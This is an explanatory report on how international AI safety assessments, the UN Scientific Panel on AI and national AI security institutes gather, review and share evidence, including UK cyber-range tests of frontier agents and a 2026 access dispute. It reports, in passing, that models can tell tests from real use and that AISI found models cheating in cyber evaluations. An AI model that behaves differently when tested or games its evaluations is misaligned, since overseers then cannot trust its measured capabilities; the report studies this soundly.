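Both bodies have reported that AI models can sometimes tell a test from real use. This claim is useful to trace through the process because it affects how far anyone can trust an institute's results.

The writers first have to find the relevant research. In medicine, a systematic review lists the databases and search terms used, so others can repeat the search to see what it missed. Under the 2024 principles, the Safety Report's writers should be comprehensive, but neither the principles nor the resolution for the UN Panel prescribes a method like this. Both groups probably rely a good deal on what their members already know and what reviewers send them. A hundred experts are unlikely to overlook a famous paper on models that can tell when they are being tested, but they could easily miss a good study in Korean or Portuguese.

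Next they decide which sources are good enough to use. A model can be out of date before a journal finishes reviewing a paper about it, so the Safety Report's principles allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed. Writers should also state the limits of the evidence. The UN Panel cites preprints, company blogs and news reports alongside journal articles. Developers are often both the best-informed source on how models behave in tests and the one with the most at stake, so the writers have to weigh both.

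Small choices of wording affect how confident an assessment sounds. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that it "has become more common" for models to distinguish tests from deployment, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more cautious in its chapter on measurement, writing that models "may understand" when someone is testing them. Ministers might judge the problem's urgency differently depending on which sentence they read.

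The draft then goes to reviewers. For the Safety Report, outside specialists read early drafts of the parts in their field. The advisory panel, the senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society then comment on a complete draft. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. A developer can correct a factual mistake about its own model but may also press for softer wording. The writers consider each comment but do not have to accept it.

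The UN Panel's first report seems to have had less outside review. The members discussed it intensively among themselves, and they describe wider consultation with external experts as a later step. Forty people from many disciplines can catch many of each other's errors, but few of them will know the research on test-aware models well, and those who do may have written the passage.

The two groups also reach agreement differently. Bengio settles disputes over the Safety Report, and a nominee who disagrees can add a footnote. The UN Panel's text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This lets the Panel finish a report in a few months, but readers cannot tell how many members doubt a particular claim.

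The last step is publication. The Safety Report's 2026 edition came out in time for the AI summit in India that month. The UN Panel published its executive summary in all six official UN languages and the full report in English and French, then presented its findings in Geneva.

Nobody runs a model at any of these stages, so if the software behind the original experiment had a fault, the writers would probably cite the wrong number without knowing it. Repeated citation can also make a finding look stronger than it is, because ten papers may all discuss the same experiment.

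The preliminary report's discussion of jobs shows how hard it is to settle a disagreement by reading existing studies alone. The members cite an American finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They take the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

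They may be right, since Danish and American labour law differ greatly. But the two studies may also have looked at different workers or used different methods. To find out, somebody would have to apply one method to both countries. The UN Panel's mandate covers existing research only, so its members can only point out that the study is missing.

### Should governments approve the text?

The UN could have given governments much more control. In April 2025, while diplomats were still negotiating, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the University of Oxford, proposed a different design. A group of 15 to 20 independent experts would draft the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it.

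The council could have changed the experts' wording if two-thirds of its members agreed, and any single state could have added a dissenting footnote. With all 40 states voting, an amendment would have needed 27 votes, so any 14 states could have blocked a change to the experts' text. The council also needed two-thirds to approve the finished report, so the same 14 states could have stopped its publication.

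Morse and colleagues argued that governments take more notice of a report they have helped approve. They also thought a two-thirds vote would be faster than the consensus that the UN's climate panel requires. In the negotiators' draft, the 40 members of an advisory committee would serve as individuals, but Morse and colleagues wanted states to hold those seats so that countries could take a meaningful part in the work.

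The General Assembly gave all 40 seats to individual experts, with no council of states above them and no government approval of the text. According to Oweke, developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest way to guide the body's administration and a bigger role in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any government influence.

The adopted design suits a subject that changes every few months, because governments that had to approve each report might spend weeks bargaining over sentences that were already out of date. They would also be tempted to soften findings about their own companies. The Oxford design had an advantage, though, because a government that has voted for a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. Any government can now say that the UN Panel's conclusions are only the opinion of 40 people.

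The Oxford proposal was stricter about industry than the General Assembly, which only required disclosure. The proposal's expert committee would have excluded anyone with direct or significant indirect ties to companies or governments, and company experts could have filled at most three places in each working group. Oweke counts four members of the UN Panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Their inside knowledge is valuable, but the panel has to assess evidence about their employers.

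Morse and colleagues also wanted a formal link to the national institutes, and suggested that the British institute help lead a working group on AI capabilities and risks on behalf of the others. The resolution contains no such role. The preliminary report lists the network of institutes only among existing venues for discussion, which the members consider too partial and ad hoc.

### Are the questions scientific?

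The subject remains political even when governments are kept away from the text. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that many of the UN Panel's questions are "fundamentally political", such as how a country should attract investment in computing power and govern AI. Someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk, and in his view no amount of data can make that decision neutral. He also thinks the Panel's claim of independence needs more support.

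McNeil's main example is the concentration of AI in a few companies. The preliminary report warns about it, but also encourages poorer countries to adopt AI and attract private money for infrastructure. A country that does this may build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. McNeil believes the members assumed that AI should spread, as the UN has for years.

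Three weeks earlier, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had described its mandate as "scientific, not political" in its preliminary report. Its job is to document the evidence, where scientists agree and disagree, and which gaps are urgent. Governments then decide what to do. The members expect this approach to make their findings comparable across regions and able to survive changes of government.

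This is a good description of the job, but the panel's members did not always keep to it. They write that a global AI fund, which the Secretary-General had proposed, may help poorer countries. They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for permanent talks between developers, governments and scientists. Neither remark is quite a recommendation, but both favor ideas that would give a larger role to the UN, which created the panel. The panel offers little evidence that either idea would work.

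McNeil's objection is weaker against the narrower findings. Whether a model behaves differently in a test is a factual question, even if the decision to ask it reflects somebody's priorities. Every assessment involves such choices because none can cover everything. The Safety Report, for example, put frontier risks ahead of bias and privacy.

The members could answer much of the criticism by explaining how they choose their topics and by clearly distinguishing findings from judgements. They could also publish their disclosures of interest. They write their own rules, so they can do all this before the New York Dialogue.

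| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose AI, with a focus on emerging risks since 2026 | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Speed | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in 2025 | A report every year and briefs when needed; preliminary report in July 2026, next report due for May 2027 |
| Membership | More than 30 writers under one Chair, with advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU | 40 experts, appointed by the General Assembly for three years in a personal capacity |
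| Control of the text | The writers and the Chair, who has ultimate responsibility; nominees advise and, under the 2024 rules, can add dissenting footnotes | The members, by broad consensus; neither governments nor the UN approve it |

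## How does one institute's result reach the international assessments?

In March 2026 the British institute published a study of how well AI agents could attack a simulated company network. The UN Panel cited it in July, but only as an example of a new kind of test, and left out both its results and the institute's more worrying results from April and May. Of the 386 references in the Panel's report, only three lead to work by a government institute, and all three are British.

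### What the British institute measured

The Panel's reference list cites *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, by Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, without naming the institute. On its website, the AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a post from about the same time on how agents perform in "multi-step cyber-attack scenarios". Its staff had tested seven language models on two cyber ranges, which are practice networks that testers can attack without harming anyone. In April the institute referred readers to "our recent paper" for a description of one of the ranges. The title, subject and date all match, so the cited paper almost certainly reports the institute's study.

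AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes that range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The testers count completed steps, so they can see progress even when an attack fails. The other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery.

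The institute reported the first completion of all 32 steps in April, so none of the seven models in the March study can have finished them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network there, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial equipment.

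AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise models for actions that would set off an alarm. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent.

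A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because two equally good models with a success rate near one half would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so this ability was no longer limited to one developer.

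### What the UN Panel kept

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the British paper from March once, in its chapter on measurement. The Panel explains that many tests have become too easy, so evaluators are moving "from static towards dynamic, execution-based environments". In such a test, a model has to act inside a working system instead of answering a list of questions. The Panel cites two sources for this sentence, the British paper and a test of models on economically valuable work.

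The members kept the type of test and dropped nearly everything else: the number of models, the steps the models completed, the absence of defenders and the fact that a government institute did the work. The sentence is still accurate, and because it is a claim about method, it does not need the caveats that a claim about hacking would.

But the omissions change how a reader would judge what governments can do. On the same page, the members write that governments mostly depend on developers for test data, and that few organisations have invested enough in measurement to build the new environments. Both statements may be true of most countries, but a minister who reads them would not learn that the British institute had built two such environments and run the models itself. That information is useful to a government deciding whether to set up its own institute.

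The sentence was also out of date, even on the modest point for which the Panel cited the paper. The members recommend tests like this one as a way to keep benchmarks difficult, but by mid-May a model had completed both ranges. The institute had already warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart, and it was planning harder ones with active monitoring.

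### How long the results took

The institute published the April post between 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 20 April, the date of the next post in its list. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the May post came out on a Wednesday, which was 13 May.

| Date | Publication | Time before the Panel's report |
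|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Second edition of the Safety Report | About 5 months |
| March 2026 | Paper on seven models and two ranges | 3 to 4 months |
| 7 to 20 April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes the 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts | 72 to 85 days |
| 13 May 2026 | Newer version finishes them in 6 of 10 | 49 days |
| 1 June 2026 | Newest dated item in the Panel's reference list | 30 days |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel's preliminary report | – |

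The March paper took three to four months to reach the Panel's report, and the April and May results did not reach it. The most likely explanation is that whoever drafted the passage on cybersecurity did not look at the institute's website, or did not think its results added much. The members were still adding sources 19 days after the May post, so an early deadline does not explain the omission. They also cite blog posts by companies, so a preference for formal papers does not explain it either.

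The next annual report that could include the institute's results is due in May 2027, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports to the second Global Dialogue. That would be about a year after the May post and 13 months after the April one. The panel's members could publish a thematic brief sooner, but the subjects they have suggested so far do not include cybersecurity.

Models' cyber capabilities can change a lot in a year. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks almost six times as long after a year. The estimate is rough because only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than the trend predicted.

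The delay also matters because of open models, which anyone can download. In July the institute found that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, well before the Panel's next annual report. A government that relied on the Panel might not learn about these skills until criminals could already run such a model on their own computers.

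Bengio and colleagues published the second edition of the Safety Report a month before the March paper, so it could not include any of these results. The first two editions were about a year apart. If the third follows at the same interval, it will come out in February 2027, almost a year after the paper, although one of the shorter updates could cover the subject earlier.

Publishing faster also risks giving readers results before their flaws are known. On 21 July, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut may get credit for a skill it did not show, so some scores may be too high. If the Panel had printed the Mythos results on 1 July, its readers might have had to wait until May 2027 for this caveat. A web page that the members update between reports would help both results and caveats reach readers sooner.

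### Where the cyber evidence came from instead

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered Mythos Preview in a two-page box on the dangerous cyber abilities of frontier models. It mainly cites Anthropic, which made the model, and Mozilla, which used it to find faults in Firefox. The Panel reports that models found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades, and that Mozilla's monthly security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 to 423. It calls this a 1,000 per cent rise, though by its own figures the rise was at least 1,300 per cent. It also gives scores on a public benchmark, CyberGym, without a reference.

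Mozilla's evidence is valuable because it comes from real software and from an organisation other than the developer. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the box has no evidence on whether the model can link dozens of steps together without help, which the institute had tested. The box also has no test of the model by an independent evaluator, even though the members complain elsewhere that developers design most of the safety tests of their own products.

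It would have been enough to add one sentence saying that, in a British government test, the model completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. That would have supported Anthropic's warning with outside evidence and shown its limits.

Epoch AI, a non-governmental research group, did review the evidence in time. In June, its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* set out to compile all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. It also addressed the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. The Panel's box does not mention GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had a much easier job, since it was writing about one model and did not need 40 people to agree, but the Panel could have used a review like this as a starting point.

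### How many sources come from institutes

A count made for this reference found three institute entries among the Panel's 386, or less than one per cent. It included an entry if an institute published it or presents the study on its website as its own work. The three entries cover two studies, because the members list one of them twice.

Two more entries are borderline, and including both would raise the total to five. One is a paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write down, whose many authors may include institute staff. The other is draft guidance on reporting serious incidents from the European Commission, which houses the AI Office.

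| Source | Entries out of 386 | Examples of use in the Panel's report |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 3, for two studies | Testing methods; political persuasion |
| Institutes of the other nine Network members | 0 | – |
| METR | 4 | Length of tasks that agents can complete; AI research skills |
| Epoch AI, under its own name | 5 | Benchmark scores, investment and revenue |
| Anthropic, under its own name | 4 | Mythos Preview; company safety policy |
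| The Safety Report and its first update | 3 | Gaps in safety testing; risks of open models |

The percentage overstates the neglect because most of the Panel's subjects, from farming to children's toys, are outside the institutes' work. The chapter on measurement is a fairer test, and one of its 17 references is to an institute study, or three if both borderline entries count.

The number of references is also a poor measure of how much the Panel used each one. The institute's other study, on how chatbots persuade people, appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025, seven months before the Panel's report. This time the members did report results. They write that extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive and that instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive, and they return to the study in a box on elections. An institute's findings can therefore reach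 an international assessment in some detail, and publication in a famous journal probably helped.

The Panel does not cite AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* or the Network's joint tests, and these omissions are harder to defend. It cites other studies for the claim that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. The Network's exercise in ten languages also produced a surprising result on privacy, which would have usefully complicated that claim.

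Institute findings may also reach the Panel through the Safety Report, which the members cite in about eight places, including their passage on how little governments see of developers' tests. The institute described the 2024 interim edition as "coordinated by AISI", and the 2026 edition has a publication number from the ministry that houses the institute. The count excludes these three entries because Bengio and his writers control the text. This indirect route is slower, and a finding can lose caveats when the Safety Report summarizes it and again when the Panel cites the report.

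METR, a research non-profit, has had more success getting its numbers noticed. It estimates the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, and updates the estimate as new models come out. The Panel includes METR's trend in a chart and in its executive summary, where it cites "one study" for a doubling time of four to seven months. A single figure that covers many models is easier to quote than a series of posts about individual tests.

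The British institute, AISI, had a figure of the same kind, 4.7 months, based on its own cyber tasks and timings of human experts. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model. AISI also calculated 4.2 months from METR's results for software. The two sets of tasks differ, so this does not repeat METR's test, but it suggests that the fast pace is not specific to METR's tasks. The Panel could have used the institute's estimate to tell governments that two organisations, one of them public, had measured a similar trend.

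## Who gets access to the models, and what may be shared?

The British institute could run its simulated attacks on Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to let it. Most of the leading developers are American, and they mostly give governments access voluntarily. The EU AI Office has had the legal power to evaluate models since August 2026, but the British institute has to ask developers for access. If a developer refuses, an institute can still test the model once it is on general sale. But if the developer sells the model only to selected customers, the institute is limited to reviewing what others publish, as the UN Panel does.

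### What access adds

Someone who has only the developer's report must take its test results on trust. A customer can test the released product, but only with its safeguards on. A tester with pre-deployment access may get a version without safeguards, and can warn the developer before release. The developer must trust a tester even more to let them study how it trained the model, because that information would help a competitor.

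Any institute can download an open model, remove its safeguards and test it without permission. Open models have recently trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, so an institute without special access can study roughly the same hacking abilities about half a year later. That delay is acceptable for research on methods, but too long for advising on the closed model's release.

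Some tests also depend on government secrets. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could run evaluations on national security, because these need "very sensitive knowledge". To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, for example, a tester has to know which steps are hard. The developer wants to protect its model and the government its knowledge, so both have reasons to limit what the institute shares.

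The arrangement worked well in April 2026. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) noted that the British institute published its cyber results within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that the government wrote to business leaders two days later. He attributed this speed partly to the institute's ability to offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary. He also thought the response lacked any enforcement power.

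The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* shows how a result can change on its way to the public. It told companies that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. In February, the institute had estimated 4.7 months, and only for cyber tasks. The government may have had a newer figure. The difference looks small, but over a year it means an eightfold increase rather than a nearly sixfold one.

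### What Britain and the United States should share

An institute that tests models has methods, software and results, but also a list of the weaknesses it found, test questions that could help a criminal, and whatever the developer told it in confidence. The Network's members promised to share some of this "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tried to work out what would be appropriate for the two institutes that had the most to share, based on their interests rather than those of the smaller members.

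The most practical reason for the American and British institutes to share is that it saves work. Other institutes that see their early research, methods and software can move on to the next problem instead of solving the same one again. Sharing also helps American and British developers, who would otherwise face different demands from every government, and makes developers less likely to move to the country with the weakest standards. Other countries also bear some of the risk from American and British models. Thurnherr thought openness would show them that the two institutes took this seriously, which might make closer cooperation possible later.

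However, a company whose secrets leak may stop cooperating, and an institute without legal powers can do little about that. Competitors can also learn from a leaked test result which line of research is worth pursuing, and criminals could use a good elicitation method to get dangerous answers out of a model. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, since work that makes a system safer often makes it more reliable and therefore more useful.

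Thurnherr also mentioned some smaller drawbacks. Sharing takes staff time, and an institute that has announced a strategy to several partners may find it harder to change that strategy. If the institutes avoid all duplication, they may also end up relying on a single method and its faults. The members' discovery of Singapore's scoring problem in the pilot supports this last point.

Her proposal comes down to two questions about any piece of information:

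1. Might it include a company's sensitive secrets?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research on capabilities or endanger national security?

If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information with the Network by default. If the answer to either is yes, it should withhold it from the Network for now, though it might share it with a trusted ally. Less clear cases need individual decisions based on the country's priorities.

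Thurnherr's first group, which she called "no brainers", includes standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons on how to run an institute. Her "gray area" covers early research, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, detailed testing methods, and test results shared after a model's release. The "high trust" group contains test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at developers, and developers' secrets.

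Under this scheme, the same test result is "high trust" the day before a release and "gray" the day after, because a leak can no longer spoil the launch or tip off a competitor. Unfortunately, another government would have most use for the result before the release.

The proposal gives less guidance on hard cases than on easy ones. Thurnherr leaves decisions about the "gray area" to national priorities, although it includes most of what a smaller institute would want from a larger one. She acknowledged that her categories were too broad and that splitting them up would leave fewer cases unclear. The British institute has since been more open than her scheme required, at least with its main findings, and published the Mythos results on its website, where every member of the Network could read them. This kind of result probably belongs with the "no brainers", because a score and a description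 of the test give an attacker very little.

### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian institute started from the opposite assumption. ISED, the federal ministry that houses the institute, advises evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to be as open as possible and to justify whatever they hold back. It recommends that they publish the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and their relationship with the developer.

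The post gives an example of what readers lose when a score comes without its uncertainty limits. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent on other questions of the same kind. If a second model answers 87 correctly, nobody can yet tell which is better, so a ministry that sees only the two scores may buy the worse model.

The advice on relationships also applies to the institutes. The British institute needs the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, so a reader may want to know whether the developer chose the version tested, limited the testing time or saw the report before publication. Publishing these conditions would reveal no secrets and would help a body like the UN Panel decide how much weight to give the result.

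The material ISED would withhold includes test data that is dangerous in itself, such as correct answers to questions about making a weapon. Evaluators can instead explain how they made and checked the data, and perhaps invent a few harmless examples. ISED would also withhold anything that would work as instructions for a jailbreak. The public can have a general description, while the developer gets the details it needs to fix the flaw.

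The third is ordinary test questions, because a developer may train its next model on anything that appears online. A model that gets 90 per cent of the public questions right but only 70 per cent of similar hidden ones was probably trained on the public ones. ISED thinks evaluators would have to hide a large share of their questions, since developers can generate many similar ones from those that are published. It suggests that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, could keep the hidden questions and run the tests.

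ISED and Thurnherr agree on most of this, but ISED trusts the Network more. ISED considers the Network's members suitable recipients for details of jailbreaks, sent over a secure channel. Thurnherr put detailed testing methods in her gray area because each additional recipient could leak them. If every institute had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4 per cent with two holders and about 18 per cent with ten.

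Those figures are invented, but the problem is real, and the members differ widely in size and experience. The answer probably depends on the jailbreak. If it works on many models and nobody knows how to fix it, telling one ally may be enough. If the developer has already fixed the flaw, the jailbreak could be shared with all ten members at little risk.

Taken together, the two proposals suggest roughly the following order. No government has adopted it as a rule.

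| Information | Widest sensible audience | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| General methods, reporting standards, testing software | The public | None in most cases |
| Main results for a released model, with their uncertainty | The public | None in most cases |
| Early research, forecasts, detailed results | The Network, case by case | Rivals could learn which research is promising |
| Working jailbreaks and elicitation methods | The developer and government testers it can trust | Attackers could use them |
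| Test questions about weapons or hacking | Vetted people who need them | The answers are instructions |
| Hidden questions for ordinary tests | The institute that keeps them | Developers could train on them |
| Results for an unreleased model, security incidents at a developer | A close ally, if anyone | Commercial secrets and the risk of theft |
| Model weights and training methods | Nobody outside the institute | A thief would have the model itself |

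The last row is stricter than Thurnherr, who left room for sharing even a company's secrets with an ally. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it without the developer. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If the developers can't protect the weights, a small institute will hardly do better. An ally usually doesn't need the weights, because the institute that has access can run the ally's test and send back the scores.

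### Agreements between two countries

The Network's members have not announced a secure channel for the group, so agreements between two countries are the most likely route for sensitive material. Britain signed one with Australia and one with Canada in 2026.

The AI ministers of Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries' institutes will exchange information on what frontier models can do, including in cyber attacks and defence. They will also share research findings, collaborate on testing methods and possibly exchange staff. Australia announced its institute only six months before the agreement, and it can learn a lot from people who have already run such tests.

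The Canadian agreement goes further. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), dated 13 October, extends a partnership that began in May 2024. The two governments promise regular exchanges on new capabilities and risks, and will share information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are an intelligence alliance whose governments have handled each other's secrets for decades, so they already have the vetted staff and secure systems that the Network lacks. Britain and Canada will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but have not yet agreed on either.

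Sharing sensitive findings through Five Eyes channels is sensible, but it divides the Network. Four of its ten members belong to the Five Eyes. The other six, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Kenya and the EU, may never hear about findings shared this way. France and Singapore could make their own agreements with Britain, but Kenya has no dedicated institute to sign one.

Neither announcement offers the partner access to a model. Britain probably couldn't promise that, since the models belong to developers whose agreements are with the British institute alone. Australia and Canada can therefore learn what Britain finds, but only if Britain gets to test the model, which was suddenly in doubt in September 2026.

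### The access dispute of autumn 2026

In June, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, these shut out foreign users almost entirely. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, relaying Financial Times reporting, attributed the restrictions to a jailbreak that the authorities had discovered. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

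On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted American organisations. It did not give the British institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Minval Politika reported that some British officials suspected the American government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation.

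The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing model that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted a more reassuring passage, in which de Zoete pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter confirmed that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, but not that the White House was responsible.

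On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

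Officials of both governments described the request, which is good evidence that it existed, but neither official gave a name. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quoted the American official as saying that having the United States review models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either the British institute tested Astra after an American review or Astra was an exception. Either way, such a policy would explain why Mythos 5.1 stayed in the United States, though nobody has confirmed the connection.

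The dispute ended, at least publicly, within three weeks. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in London that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

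Narayan's statement is the firmest evidence that testing was under way, but Argon is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list the other models, so he did not confirm that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had also never confirmed a wider loss of access. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan spoke of working with the US government "to retain access", which suggests that Britain had never lost it.

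Some later accounts overstated the evidence. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models and that this had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The earlier reports described a request, and Anthropic had launched the restricted model more than three weeks before the first of those reports appeared.

### When one member's government controls access

White House officials understandably wanted to secure American government systems before sharing the model with partners, because a model that can find flaws in widely used software may find them in those systems too. That argument is weaker when the partner is the British institute, whose staff look for dangerous abilities so that they can report them. Britain also has government systems to protect, and it can't prepare them for a model it has not seen.

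The British institute can still do useful work if the American review takes two weeks and the release is a month away, but pre-deployment access is useless if the review lasts until the release. The American institute, which would presumably carry out much of this review, is small. By the end of November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Even with experts borrowed from other departments, a queue seems likely when several companies launch models in the same week.

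The Network has no authority over its members, so it could do nothing about this. Narayan credited the breakthrough to conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles III, and The Telegraph reported that he had also lobbied for it. The other members had little reason to expect the same treatment, since few of them can offer the Americans as much as Britain, which has the world's best-funded institute and a close intelligence partnership with the United States.

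If Britain can't test a model, Australia and Canada won't receive British findings on it, and the assessment bodies will have one less independent source to compare with the developer's claims. Most of the Network therefore depends on a US government decision for evidence about the most capable closed models, even when that evidence comes from Britain.

When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The request seems to have been informal, so it was easy to withdraw and would be just as easy to repeat.

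A British law on access to models would help only in part. In November, a Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wanted a new regulator that could require independent checks and delay or prohibit a model's deployment, with the institute as a separate source of technical evidence. Such a regulator could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so that condition wouldn't have applied. A developer might also choose to delay its British launch rather than defy the White House.

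Legal powers would also change what the institute can share. Thurnherr thought that staying on good terms with companies might matter less once an institute could compel them to hand over information. That would remove one of her main reasons for discretion, but the other, the danger of leaks, would remain.

On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation on a voluntary basis. It also proposed four international guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. Andy Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree to the guardrails at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He will need the approval of both the United States and China, according to a Politico analysis that Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relayed in December.

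## Where does the work overlap, and what does nobody do?

Several bodies now review the evidence on AI safety, and more publish advice on how to test a model. But no international body investigates AI incidents, institutes rarely repeat each other's tests, and most institutes cannot make a developer act on their findings.

In the table, "partly" means a body does some of the task or helps others with it. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes principles and reports on AI and keeps a database of AI incidents. It has also absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, a research body of 28 countries and the EU. The standards bodies are the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and SC 42, the joint committee of ISO and the IEC.

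| Task | Institutes | Network | Safety Report | UN Panel | OECD | Standards bodies | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Several, but few in depth |
| Repeating tests | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Hardly anyone |
| Guidance on methods | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Several |
| Formal standards | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | Standards bodies, with drafts from institutes |
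| Reviewing evidence | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Several |
| Investigating incidents | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No international body |
| Helping countries without an institute | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Everyone a little |
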